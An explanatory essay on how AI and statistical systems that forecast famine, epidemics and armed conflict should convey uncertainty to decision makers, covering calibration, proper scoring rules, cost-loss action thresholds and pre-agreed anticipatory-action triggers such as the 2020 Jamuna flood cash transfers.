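# How AI systems that forecast crises should communicate uncertainty to decision makers

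## Crisis forecasts and the people who act on them

Crisis forecasters estimate, weeks or months ahead, where hunger, epidemics or armed conflict will break out or get worse, so that governments and aid agencies can act early. Much of their work rests on statistics and human judgement, but they now also use machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from past data, and language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. All of these forecasts are uncertain. The people who receive them still have to spend money, move supplies or change policy, and specialists disagree about how to communicate the uncertainty to them.

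On 27 November 2026, two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP), issued a typical warning, their twice-yearly list of hunger hotspots. These are places where the agencies expect acute food insecurity to worsen significantly over the next six months. FAO's news release, *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots*, lists 16 hotspots, up from 13 in June. The agencies project that up to 3 million people in Zimbabwe will face high levels of acute food insecurity in the months to March 2027. In Sudan, they see a risk of famine in 13 areas of North Darfur and South Kordofan through January, "under a reasonable worst-case scenario".

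An official in a donor country's aid ministry has to decide how to act on this warning. "Up to 3 million" is the top of a range. A reasonable worst case is worse than the outcome analysts think most likely, but the phrase gives no probability, and one careful reader could take it to mean a one in ten chance while another takes it to mean one in three. For South Sudan, the agencies had to rely on an analysis whose projections ended in July 2026, four months before the warning came out. Funding for food aid in the five worst hotspots fell from $5.1 billion in 2022 to $2.0 billion in 2025, so funding aid to Darfur probably means not funding it somewhere else. The official would want to know how much more likely famine is in one place than in the other.

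### What the systems put out

Most food warnings use one scale, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). FAO and WFP's *Hunger Hotspots* (2026), the June edition of the list, pairs each IPC phase with a response:

| IPC phase | Condition of households | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Minimal | Meet their needs without unusual measures | Build resilience |
| 2 Stressed | Eat just enough, but cannot afford some other essentials | Protect livelihoods |
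| 3 Crisis | Go short of food, or avoid it only by using up what they live from | Urgent: protect livelihoods, close food gaps |
| 4 Emergency | Have large food gaps, with very high malnutrition and excess deaths, or sell off their last assets | Urgent: save lives and livelihoods |
| 5 Catastrophe/Famine | Lack food almost entirely; starvation and death are evident | Urgent: prevent widespread death |

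Phase 5 is called Catastrophe when it applies to a household and Famine when it applies to a whole area, so households can be in Catastrophe while their area is not in Famine. A Famine classification requires evidence that at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, about 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day. By then many people have already died, and FAO and WFP call waiting for the declaration "a failure of foresight". An official who wants to prevent a famine therefore has to act on a forecast.

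The best-known forecaster is the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the United States government funds. According to its website, its analysts publish maps of the most likely IPC phase in each area, one for the next four months and one for up to eight. They call these phases "IPC-compatible", meaning that they follow the IPC's rules but national partners have not necessarily agreed to the result. Every month they also estimate how many people will need aid eight months later, so that donors can plan (Button, 2026, *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises*). An official who compares a map of the most likely phase with a statement about a worst case can easily think they contradict each other, although they describe different possible outcomes.

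Some of the estimates are ranges. FEWS NET projected that 15.0 to 15.9 million people in Ethiopia would be in Phase 3 or 4 in July 2026, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia's Food Insecurity Remains Acute*. A range like this becomes a prediction interval when the forecaster states the probability, such as 90%, that the true figure will fall inside it. Without that probability, a reader cannot tell whether 17 million would be a mild surprise or close to impossible.

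WFP runs a more automated system, HungerMap Live. The first version, from January 2020, used AI mainly to estimate current food insecurity in countries that lacked data, and could do little forecasting, according to UN News (2026). The version released in April 2026 covers more than 50 countries and adds AI-assisted forecasts of food needs in 16 of them. The system's forecasts have tended to look only a short way ahead. In *Forecasting trends in food security with real time data*, Herteux, Raeth and colleagues forecast food consumption day by day for 60 days in regions of Mali, Nigeria, Syria and Yemen.

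All these products depend on household surveys, and less survey data is being collected. WFP's interviews fell by 30% in 2025 and FAO's emergency data collection by about 31%. FEWS NET went offline in January 2025, when the US government paused foreign aid, and stayed offline until June. The World Bank counts this among the strains on its own food security estimates. *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase* (Schoenthaler, 2026) reports an FAO official's warning that the aid cuts are also undermining data collection on the scale of the crisis.

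Epidemic forecasts look much less far ahead and routinely express uncertainty in numbers. *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* (Lutz, Huynh and colleagues, 2019) describes FluSight, a challenge that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run since the 2013–14 influenza season. Each week, teams of modellers submit forecasts that give the probability of a stated event in a stated place and period. A forecast of the season's peak, for example, might give a 10% chance to the first week of January, 70% to the second and 20% to the third. In the design the paper describes, teams also forecast the share of doctor's visits for influenza-like illness "one to four weeks ahead". Because data arrived late, the one-week forecast covered the week just past and the two-week forecast covered the current week, so health officials could see only two weeks into the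 future. The CDC has since moved its main target to hospital admissions. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which academic modellers set up with the CDC in 2020, worked in much the same way for cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and merged the teams' submissions into one forecast.

Conflict forecasts look further ahead and concern rarer events. The Violence Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by researchers in Oslo and Uppsala, forecasts monthly deaths in armed conflict for countries and for grid cells about 55 km across. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that UN bodies and governments put such forecasts into the dashboards they use for decisions. For the challenge, 13 teams forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025. VIEWS asked them for a distribution of possible death tolls because a single best guess hides what users most want to see.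 Before a war starts, that guess is nearly always zero. An expected toll is also ambiguous, since 1.2 expected deaths could mean a 60% chance of two deaths or a 1% chance of 120.

Two other conflict systems forecast different things. Conflict Forecast, an academic project, publishes risk scores for 180 countries, up to a year ahead. It scores the risk that a country will go from no deaths in a month to some, and the risk that it will pass a set rate of deaths per million inhabitants. The model draws on millions of newspaper articles. The team never adjusts a score by hand, and admits that this will lead to some errors a country expert would avoid. ACLED, an organisation that records political violence event by event, runs the Conflict Alert System (CAST), which forecasts the number of violent events in the coming months.

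### Where AI enters

The most established use of AI in crisis forecasting is to calculate estimates from prices, rainfall, past violence or clinic reports. HungerMap, VIEWS and most of the influenza entries use statistical and machine-learning models in this way, and anyone can compare the models' past estimates with what happened.

Language models are used at several stages of crisis forecasting, and the stage matters. Some prepare the inputs. *AI and Global Food Security*, by Curtis, Swanson and Welsh, describes ZeroHungerAI, a World Bank project that uses language models to turn local news into frequent indicators of food insecurity, which can then feed other models. FEWS NET staff use language models to search thousands of old reports for links between the causes of hunger. Other language models help people search and explain. The University of Maryland's *AI can help predict food crises*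 describes researchers' proposal that analysts use ordinary language to search decades of past reports for situations that resemble the present one. A summary written by a language model doesn't change the forecast, but it can change how a reader understands it, for example by turning "20%" into "may well happen".

A language model can also make the forecast. Someone gives it recent reports, asks whether a given district will reach Phase 5 by March, and gets back a percentage with a paragraph of reasons. The model produces both the number and the reasons, and fluent reasons are no evidence that the number is good. *Using AI to Fight World Hunger* (Swanson, Curtis and colleagues, 2026) describes AI that automates triggers, the forecast values agreed in advance that release money or start a planned action. With automated triggers, officials decide what to do before the forecast is made.

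### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 districts a probability of crisis for the coming season, and that crises then strike 50 of them. The base rate, meaning how often the event happens in general, is 5%. An agency warns every district whose forecast is 40% or higher. With invented but plausible numbers, the result looks like this:

| | Crisis followed | No crisis followed |
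|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 25 correct warnings | 15 false alarms |
| **No warning** | 25 missed crises | 935 quiet districts, rightly left alone |

Half the crises came without a warning. If the agency lowers its cut-off from 40% to 10%, it catches 42 of the 50 crises but raises 88 false alarms. The false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that are false alarms, rises from 38% to 68%, even though the forecasts are the same. Of the 90 districts with forecasts between 10% and 40%, 17 had a crisis and 73 did not, and the forecasts don't separate the two groups well enough for the agency to warn the 17 without also warning the 73. For a given model, any cut-off that reduces missed crises increases false alarms, and vice versa. Reducing both requires a better model, one that gives higher probabilities to the districts that will have a crisis and lower probabilities to those that won't.

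Accuracy is also a poor measure of forecasts for rare events. An agency that never issued a warning would be right about 95% of these districts. In the VIEWS data, 87% of country-months and 99% of grid-cell-months have no conflict deaths, so a forecast that always predicted peace would be highly accurate but useless.

The false alarm cell also includes some successes. A WFP officer in Somalia told UN News that his team had known of a deterioration in advance, without waiting for children's malnutrition to worsen. If aid then keeps malnutrition from rising, a simple count records the warning as a false alarm. Such a forecast is self-defeating because acting on it makes it wrong.

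The user of a forecast can also make mistakes, either by over-relying on it (following its advice when it is wrong) or by under-relying on it (rejecting its advice when it is right). When the forecast is a probability, a single outcome rarely shows whether the user has done either. An official who ships food because of a 40% forecast of famine, and then sees no famine, has not made a mistake if the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events given 40% happen about 40% of the time. Treating the 40% as a certainty would be over-reliance, and so would trusting the figure after a shock unlike anything in the model's data. Button quotes a FEWS NET engineer who gives the war in Ukraine, and the jump in wheat and fertilizer prices it caused, as an example of such a shock.

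### Who decides, and what a mistake costs them

The same 40% forecast can justify early action by one office but not by another, because their action thresholds can differ. An action threshold is the probability above which acting early costs less on average than waiting, and it depends on what the action costs and what it saves.

Ministers in the affected country make the choices that are hardest to reverse. They can ask for foreign aid, declare an emergency, import grain or close a border, and they do so in public. In 2026, for example, seven countries in West and Central Africa had bans on cereal exports in force. FEWS NET (2026) found that the bans helped keep staple prices unusually low, which benefits buyers but reduces the income of households that sell crops.

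Donors commit large sums and need long notice, since food bought abroad takes months to arrive. FEWS NET's eight-month horizon is meant for them, as were the briefings on the June hotspots that FAO and WFP gave to WFP's Executive Board, the governments that oversee the agency. A donor can hold back a later instalment but can't move money already spent in one country to another.

Health officials plan vaccination campaigns, antiviral drug supplies and hospital staffing over weeks, so a forecast two weeks ahead is still useful to them. A false alarm does relatively little harm because they can often adjust the following week.

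Field managers work to strict deadlines. In *Bracing for El Niño*, FAO asks for $202 million to protect 8.8 million people in 22 countries, about $23 each, with cash, drought-tolerant seed, water storage and protection for livestock. Seed that arrives after planting is close to worthless, so waiting for certainty amounts to deciding not to send it. How much a false alarm wastes is less clear than the appeals suggest. In June, FAO and WFP wrote that a dollar of early action can avoid "up to $7" in losses and response costs, while in April WFP had put the saving from its own programmes at $7 or more. An official setting a threshold for action needs to know whether $7 is the most or the least that a dollar can save.

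### Five views and the facts between them

Views on how forecasters should warn officials fall roughly into five camps. Some want forecasters to state probabilities and leave the weighing to officials, because only officials know their own costs. Others prefer a recommendation or a trigger agreed in advance, because officials who have to interpret a number under pressure tend to wait. Advocates of conditional forecasts want a separate forecast for each action an official might take, because they think what matters is the difference the action makes. Many practitioners, including Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues (2026) in *Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security*, want expert analysts to assess the model's output before officials act on it. A sceptical camp holds that wording is seldom the obstacle. Curtis, Swanson and Welsh note that even perfect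 data and accurate forecasts may not overcome political priorities and lack of resources.

Much of this disagreement is about facts. If crisis forecasts are poorly calibrated, a bare percentage is misleading and an analyst is useful. If officials misread percentages or don't want them, triggers look better. But a trigger set low enough to catch most crises will produce many false alarms, so its value also depends on whether false alarms make officials less likely to respond. The value of a human check depends on what makes people follow AI advice too much or too little, because an analyst adds nothing by always agreeing with the model and does harm by overruling it when it is right. If officials fail to act on clear, accurate warnings as often as on vague ones, the sceptics are right and the effort should go elsewhere.

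## The case for giving decision makers probabilities

A famine forecaster knows more than a minister about rainfall, prices and past crises. The minister knows what a grain shipment costs, what else the money could buy, and how much risk of disaster the government will accept. A good decision depends on both how likely a famine is and what is at stake. Supporters of stating probabilities argue that only a probability lets the forecaster and the minister each contribute what they know without guessing the rest.

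A forecaster who issues warnings without probabilities has to decide how likely a crisis must be before she warns. The right cut-off depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed crisis, so setting it at 40% involves a judgement about money and lives, which she has no mandate to make and may make without noticing. The official can't undo that judgement afterwards, because a warning could mean a 41% chance or a 95% chance, and no warning could mean 39% or zero.

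The same difficulty arises in work on climate tipping points, where part of the climate system changes abruptly and perhaps irreversibly. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, conclude that each decision maker may need warnings at a different threshold, so a system with many users would typically need a "dashboard" tuned to a range of needs. If the forecaster publishes the probability, each user can apply their own threshold to it. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, cite a related result from econometrics that every user, whatever their losses, does best with a forecaster whose probabilities equal the true ones. No yes-or-no alarm is best for every user, as the arithmetic below shows.

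### What makes a probability good

Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance of harvest failure for 100 district-seasons, each covering one district in one growing season. The forecaster gives 10 of them a 60% chance, 15 a 40% chance and 75 a 4% chance. Six harvests fail in the 60% group, six in the 40% group and three in the 4% group. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated because the share of harvests that failed in each group equals the forecast chance.

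Calibrated forecasts don't always help in choosing where to send seed. Fifteen of the 100 harvests failed, so a forecaster who gave every district a 15% chance of failure would be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts wouldn't distinguish one district from another. They would lack sharpness, which is how far forecasts move from the base rate towards 0% or 100%. Sharpness isn't enough on its own either, since anyone can say 0% or 100%. In a 2007 paper, Gneiting and colleagues propose making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

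A forecasting system can look well calibrated overall even when its individual forecasts are biased. In an example from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, a master forecaster hands each task at random to one of three students, who are all biased in different ways. Every forecast is biased, but the errors offset one another so well that a standard check on the pooled record finds almost nothing wrong. The same could happen with crisis forecasts. Suppose a system gives a 30% chance of harvest failure to ten northern districts, where five harvests fail, and to ten southern districts, where one does. Six of the 20 harvests fail, which matches the forecast exactly. But the risk was 50% in the north and 10% in the south, so the forecast misled the governors of both regions. Officials should therefore ask how well calibrated a system is in places and seasons like their own, though rare crises may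 leave too few cases to measure this.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both qualities in a single number. Let *q* be the stated probability, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score for one forecast is (*q* − *o*)², and a forecaster's record is the average over all her forecasts. Lower scores are better. A perfect record scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. On the 100 district-seasons, the sharper forecaster scores 0.089 and the lazy one 0.128. Evaluators often turn this into a skill score, which is the percentage by which a forecaster's Brier score is lower than that of a reference forecast, usually the base rate. The sharper forecaster's skill score here is about 30%.

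The Brier score also gives the forecaster a reason to be honest. Suppose she believes the chance is *p* but states *q*. With probability *p* the event happens and she scores (1 − *q*)², and with probability 1 − *p* it doesn't and she scores *q*². Her expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but states *q*, her expected Brier score is the sum of two terms. The first, *p*(1 − *p*), comes from the uncertainty of the event, and she can't change it. The second penalizes the gap between *q* and *p*, and is zero only when *q* = *p*. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can't expect a better score by stating something other than her belief, and strictly proper if she expects a worse score from stating any other number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*,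 call propriety essential for evaluating forecasts and warn against rules that look sensible but lack it.

Scoring forecasters by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the most natural alternative to squaring it, rewards them for misreporting their beliefs. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes a famine has a 30% chance expects a score of 0.42 if she says 30% and 0.30 if she says 0%. She gets her best expected score by reporting 0% for any event she thinks is less than 50% likely, which includes nearly all famines and wars.

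Forecasters have other motives to misstate their probabilities. One who fears that officials will ignore 40% may say 80%. If the harvest forecaster does this for her 15 middling districts, her Brier score worsens from 0.089 to 0.113, so exaggerating hurts her score over a long record. Public forecasting platforms use the same incentive. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), GJ Open scores its forecasters with the Brier score and Metaculus with the logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper and penalizes confident errors much more heavily. Someone who gave zero probability to an event that happened gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score.

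The incentive to report honest probabilities has limits in crisis work. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. With the Brier skill score, the gain from hedging becomes negligible only as the number of forecasts grows, and a famine forecaster may have few. Scoring a forecast against the outcome is also fair only if nobody's response to the forecast changed that outcome.

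Forecasters can score ranges in a similar way. Gneiting and Raftery propose an interval score, where lower is better, that adds the width of the range to a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For a 90% prediction interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the range missed. Suppose FEWS NET had assigned a 90% probability to its projection of 15.0 to 15.9 million people in Ethiopia, and the true figure turned out to be 17 million. The score would be 22.9, with 0.9 for the width and 22 for the miss. An interval of 13 to 18 million would have scored 5. The score therefore encourages forecasters to give ranges as narrow as their actual uncertainty allows, but no narrower.

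### When to act

The official's half of the work needs only two more numbers. Protecting a district costs *C*, and a failure in an unprotected district costs *L*. Assume for now that protection prevents the whole loss. Protecting then costs *C* for certain. Waiting costs *L* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, which averages *pL*. Protecting is cheaper on average when *C* < *pL*, that is, when

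*p* > *C*/*L*.

This is the cost-loss rule, and *C*/*L* is the action threshold. If protection costs 2 million and an unprotected failure costs 10 million, the threshold is 20%.

On the 100 district-seasons, an official who never acts loses 150 million to 15 failures. Acting everywhere costs 200 million, so without a forecast the best policy is never to act. An official who acts wherever the chance of failure exceeds 20% protects 25 districts for 50 million and loses 30 million to three unprotected failures, a total of 80 million. If the forecaster instead sends only an alarm, with its threshold fixed at 50%, the official protects 10 districts, misses nine failures and pays 110 million in total. Perfect foresight would cost 30 million, the price of protecting only the 15 districts that fail. Acting on the probabilities therefore saves 70 million of the 120 million that perfect foresight could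 save, while acting on the alarm saves 40 million.

Other officials may face the same risks but different costs. In the table, one official has a cheap measure, such as advising farmers by radio, and another has an expensive one. A failure without protection still costs 10 million. The entries are total costs in millions.

| Policy | Districts protected | Failures missed | Protection costs 0.3 | Protection costs 2 | Protection costs 5 |
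|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 15 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Always act | 100 | 0 | **30** | 200 | 500 |
| Act above 20% | 25 | 3 | 37.5 | **80** | 155 |
| Act above 50% | 10 | 9 | 93 | 110 | **140** |
| Perfect foresight | 15 | 0 | 4.5 | 30 | 75 |

Each official does best with a different policy, marked in bold. Any single alarm would serve two of them badly, but all three can find their best policy if they have the probabilities.

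The example also shows why the false alarm ratio is a poor measure of a warning system. At the 20% threshold, 13 of the 25 warnings are false alarms. At 50%, only four of 10 are, which looks better but costs the official 30 million more. The difference comes from the 15 districts at 40%. Protecting them costs 30 million and prevents 60 million of losses, even though nine of the 15 harvests would have been fine anyway. The calculation leaves out the possibility that repeated false alarms may make people slower to respond. If they do, the official should add that cost to *C*, which raises the threshold.

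### The same arithmetic for war

Wars are much rarer than bad harvests, which raises the false alarm ratio, and far more damaging, which lowers the threshold for acting. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, who developed Conflict Forecast, examined what this means for prevention in *Why we fail to prevent civil wars* (2016). Civil wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths break out in roughly 2% of country-years. Mueller and Rauh's model could flag almost 90% of outbreaks a year ahead, but it would also flag about 20% of the country-years without one. In 1,000 country-years, it would flag 18 of the 20 outbreaks and 196 of the 980 years without one. An agency that used it would raise about 12 warnings for each one that came true.

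Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, look at smaller outbreaks, counting any month in which someone dies in armed conflict. Such an outbreak follows 3% of peaceful months, but the risk depends on how long peace has lasted. Just after a conflict ends, the chance of renewed violence in the next month is close to 40%. It falls to about 0.5% after more than two years of peace and about 0.2% after more than ten. Officials hardly need a model to know that a country just out of war is at risk. In countries with a decade of peace, a model using only conflict history ranked risks hardly better than chance. After Mueller and Rauh added the topics of more than four million newspaper articles, the model could distinguish a month before an outbreak from a quiet month 79% of the time.

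Mueller and Rauh then put costs on the outcomes, choosing round numbers because good estimates don't exist. They assumed that an outbreak costs $100 billion, and that an intervention costs $1 billion a month and prevents one in four of the outbreaks it is aimed at. A missed outbreak therefore costs $100 billion, a false alarm $1 billion and a correct warning $76 billion on average, because the intervention usually fails. When action prevents only a share *e* of the loss, the threshold in the cost-loss rule becomes *C*/(*eL*), which here is 1/(0.25 × 100), or 4%. Mueller and Rauh found their threshold by trying cut-offs on their model's forecasts for 2005 to 2020 instead of using this formula. Total costs were lowest at 4.7%. When they assumed that only one intervention in 20 works, the formula gives 20% and their search gave a similar figure. The agreement suggests that the model's percentages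 were roughly right near those values, though it is only an indirect check.

The cut-off determines the number of interventions. The best policy would have been to intervene about 25 times a month worldwide if interventions were effective, and about 10 times if they were ineffective. In the effective case, outbreaks follow only 16% of interventions, but the policy still saves money. A hundred interventions cost $100 billion, 16 of them precede a real outbreak, and preventing a quarter of those outbreaks saves $400 billion. Over the whole period, Mueller and Rauh estimate savings of $13 trillion with effective interventions and $1 trillion with ineffective ones, compared with never intervening.

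Their case studies show that counting hits and misses can be a crude way to judge forecasts. The model gave Lesotho a raised risk around its 2014 political crisis. Gunfire broke out in an alleged coup attempt that August, but the conflict database recorded no deaths, so the warning counts as a false alarm. In Belarus, the model missed the violence of August 2020. In Tunisia and Cameroon, the risk stayed above the intervention threshold for a long time before violence began. The month-ahead warnings in those earlier months were wrong, but a government with a slow-acting remedy would have wanted them.

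Mueller and Rauh (2016) found that waiting until fighting starts has too small a benefit to justify the delay, even though by then there is little doubt about where to intervene. They calculated that waiting reduces the number of interventions per war prevented only from about five to about three, because stopping a war is much harder than preventing one. *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024), a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), models the choice over time. It sorts countries into 12 stages from stable peace to intense violence and estimates the chance of moving between stages each quarter. A country at very low risk has a 97% chance of still being at very low risk three months later. A country in heavy fighting almost never returns directly to stable peace, and has to pass through a long period of high risk in which war often resumes.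 Policies in the model cost money and shift these chances a little.

Each dollar spent on prevention returns an estimated $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence, up to $103 in high-risk countries that have seen violence recently, and $27 where violence is already intense. An earlier World Bank estimate was $16. The new figures are higher because the model counts the later wars that a first war tends to lead to.

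I would not put these dollar figures in a budget request.

A cautious treasury official might give that reply, and the paper's appendix supports it. The neutral scenario assumes that policies work in 5% of cases, and the pessimistic one assumes 2%. In the pessimistic scenario, if the calculation also leaves out the effect of war on economic growth, spending pays for itself in only four of the 12 stages, all of them high-risk stages short of open war. So the case for acting on forecasts in visibly risky countries is stronger than the case for spending on prevention everywhere.

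In *If You Only Have a Hammer*, Rauh, Seimon and colleagues (2024) use the same kind of model to estimate the gain from using forecasts at more than 60% of GDP. They also find that good tools for ending wars weaken the incentive to prevent them, presumably because wars then do less damage, while good prevention strengthens the incentive to end wars, since the peace that follows is more likely to last. The British foreign ministry wanted a model of this kind, and Mueller, Rauh and Ruggieri describe its version, which lets staff simulate changes of strategy, in *Dynamic Early Warning and Action Model*.

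### Unknown costs and unpriced lives

All of this assumes that somebody knows *C* and *L*. Du Plessis and colleagues say a decision maker would need to know the possible futures, the available actions, and the costs and benefits of acting or not. They expect people to know these much better for the near future than for the distant one, and note that the costs often differ between populations. Where costs differ, as with the cereal export bans in West Africa, decision makers cannot use a probability to settle whose losses should count.

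When critics object that the costs are unknown, advocates of probabilities can fairly reply that every decision implies a threshold, whether or not anyone calculates it. An office that won't spend 2 million on a district with a 40% risk is behaving as if a failure would cost less than 5 million. Writing the numbers down lets colleagues dispute them. Rough numbers are often enough. In the harvest example, any threshold between 4% and 40% leads to the same 25 districts, so the official only needs to know that a failure costs somewhere between 5 and 50 million. The reply is weaker for war, where changing one guess about how well interventions work moved the threshold from 4.7% to about 20% and ruled out more than half of the interventions.

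Lives are harder to price. The IMF paper values each life at $900,000 and each refugee's displacement at $100, which it describes as a crude assumption. Many officials would refuse to write down either figure, but they can avoid doing so by comparing uses of the same money. Suppose that protecting a district costs $2 million and would prevent 40 deaths if a crisis struck. At a 20% risk, protection saves eight lives on average, or one for every $250,000. At a 5% risk it saves two, at $1 million each. The official can fund the district at higher risk without deciding what a life is worth. Donors with fixed budgets mostly face this kind of choice, and can fund places in order until the money runs out. They need probabilities even more than officials who can choose how much to spend, because a list of places that have all passed the same alarm threshold doesn't show which to fund first.

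### Half measures and second chances

The cost-loss rule assumes two options, but real officials have more, which strengthens the case for giving them probabilities. Suppose the harvest official can also buy drought-tolerant seed for 0.4 million, which prevents 4 million of the 10 million loss. Moving from seed to full protection costs another 1.6 million and prevents another 6 million. The official should then do nothing below a 10% chance of the loss, buy only the seed between 10% and about 27%, and buy full protection above that. A single alarm can't distinguish these three cases, and several alarms set at different probabilities amount to a coarse probability forecast.

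The simple rule leaves out the option of waiting. An official who sees a 25% forecast in March may get a much better forecast in April. If full protection will still be possible then, waiting a month may be better than acting now, even though 25% is above the threshold. Mueller and Rauh list the absence of future periods as a limit of their 2021 model, and the 12-stage model partly addresses this. Most ministries have no such model, but an official can still ask the forecaster how much the probability is likely to change by the next update and when it will be too late to act.

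### When the probability is itself uncertain

A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of harvest failure may have records of hundreds of similar seasons, 30% of which ended in failure. Or she may have two models that she trusts equally, one giving 10% and the other 50%. Economists call the second case ambiguity, because the chance is itself uncertain. Crisis forecasters face ambiguity constantly. Outbreaks of war after a decade of peace are so rare that any model has few examples to learn from, survey data are becoming scarcer, and some shocks have no precedent.

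A range of probabilities differs from a prediction interval, which covers something people can later count, such as the number of hungry people. Nobody can observe whether the chance of a failed harvest was really 10% or 50%, because the harvest either fails or doesn't. Some statisticians conclude that the range is useless and the forecaster should merge it into one number. That is reasonable for a single choice between acting and waiting, because the average cost of waiting is *L* times the average probability. Two equally credible models at 10% and 50% therefore justify the same action as a well-supported 30%.

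The range of the models' estimates is also often enough to decide what to do. If the official's threshold for acting is 20% and the range runs from 30% to 60%, she should act whichever model is right. If the range includes the threshold, she can compare the possible mistakes. When protection costs 2 million and would prevent a loss of 10 million, acting if the true chance is 10% costs 1 million more on average than waiting, and waiting if it is 50% costs 3 million more than acting. An official who wants to limit her worst mistake would act.

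A range also helps a finance ministry decide how much to hold in reserve. If 100 districts each have a well-established, independent 30% risk of harvest failure, about 30 harvests will fail. If instead one model puts the risk at 10% in every district, another puts it at 50%, and the two are equally likely to be right, about 10 or about 50 harvests will fail. A relief fund that can pay for 35 failures would be too small if the higher estimate is right. The average is 30 in both situations, so a ministry given only a single percentage would not see this danger.

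Stating the range carries a political risk. Du Plessis and colleagues cite evidence that people are likely to cooperate less when they are more uncertain about where a tipping point lies. Donors who have to share the cost of a response might likewise use a wide range as a reason to let others pay. This is a good reason to state a central estimate along with the range, but a poor reason to omit the range, because donors would then learn about the disagreement when the next forecast jumped.

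A range is most useful for deciding whether to gather more information. Suppose a quick field survey could show which of the two models is right. If the probability is 10%, the official waits, at an average cost of 1 million. If it is 50%, she protects the district for 2 million. Her expected cost with the survey is therefore 1.5 million, compared with 2 million for protecting the district without it. The survey is worth up to half a million, provided that the results arrive before planting. If the forecaster had reported only "30%", she would have had no reason to order it.

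## The case for recommendations and pre-agreed triggers

An approaching flood leaves too little time to order a survey or compare models. On the Jamuna, the main channel of the Brahmaputra in Bangladesh, forecasters can predict a severe flood about ten days ahead. In 2019 the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund paid for cash aid to flooded families there, but the money arrived 100 days after the water peaked. In July 2020 the World Food Programme sent cash to 23,434 households along the river, on average seven days before the flood peaked where they lived. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Importance of Being Early?* that before the second flood the agencies had agreed which forecast would release the money, how they would use it and which fund would pay.

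Supporters of triggers blame discretion for much of the usual delay. An official who sees a 50% chance of flooding can always wait for tomorrow's more accurate forecast, and nobody will criticise her for waiting one more day. If she spends the money and the river doesn't flood, she will be blamed. So she sensibly waits, several times in a row. Donors cause a similar delay when they give only after an agency has shown that people need help, because by then people are already going hungry. Researchers at the Center for Global Development, a think tank, argue that prearranged funding and data-based triggers remove this delay and let aid workers and recipients know what to expect.

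Months before the rains, the officials who will have to act can review past floods, debate how many false alarms they will accept, and set the forecast probability that will trigger action. This partly answers the objection that an alarm contains the forecaster's own judgement about money and lives, because the officials choose the cut-off. A trigger still needs a probability forecast, but its advocates want officials to make that judgement before the forecast arrives.

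With a recommendation, the forecaster or an AI system weighs the risks on the day and advises the official, for example, to move livestock to high ground by Thursday. She doesn't have to do the calculation herself, but she can still put off the decision, which a trigger gives her much less freedom to do.

### How agencies build a trigger

Anticipatory action is aid agencies' term for help sent on the basis of a forecast, before a shock hits. The Bangladesh Red Crescent began setting flood triggers in 2015, according to the *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025) from OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office. By May 2026 the country had 24 anticipatory action frameworks covering eight hazards, according to the Anticipatory Action Technical Working Group's *Anticipatory Action Mechanism in 2026* (2026). Funding is still small. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent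 Societies (IFRC) put a record 12.7 million Swiss francs from its emergency fund into anticipatory action in 2025, about 16% of the fund's spending.

Red Cross societies write their triggers into early action protocols, and OCHA coordinates frameworks that several agencies share. In the Anticipation Hub's *FbF M&E Guide* (2019), a manual for what the Red Cross then called forecast-based financing, designers first study past damage and who was vulnerable to it, then set a danger level, look for forecasts that can predict it, and finally choose the actions.

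For the 2020 operation in Bangladesh, the agencies measured monsoon flooding on the Jamuna at a single river gauge, Bahadurabad. The government's danger level there is 19.5 metres. The agencies set theirs higher, at 20.35 metres, and matched it to a flow of 100,000 cubic metres a second, which the river reaches about once in five years.

The agencies decided when to prepare using the European Union's Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), which gives probabilities up to 15 days ahead. To decide when to pay, they relied on Bangladesh's own flood forecasting centre, which predicts water levels for the next few days. The trigger for preparing was a more than 50% chance, ten days ahead, that the flow would pass the threshold over three consecutive days. The forecast met that condition on 4 July 2020, and WFP staff began phoning households on existing aid lists to check their names and mobile-money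 accounts. On 11 July the predicted water level passed 20.35 metres, which released the cash. The first payments went out on 14 July, three days before the river was forecast to peak at the gauge.

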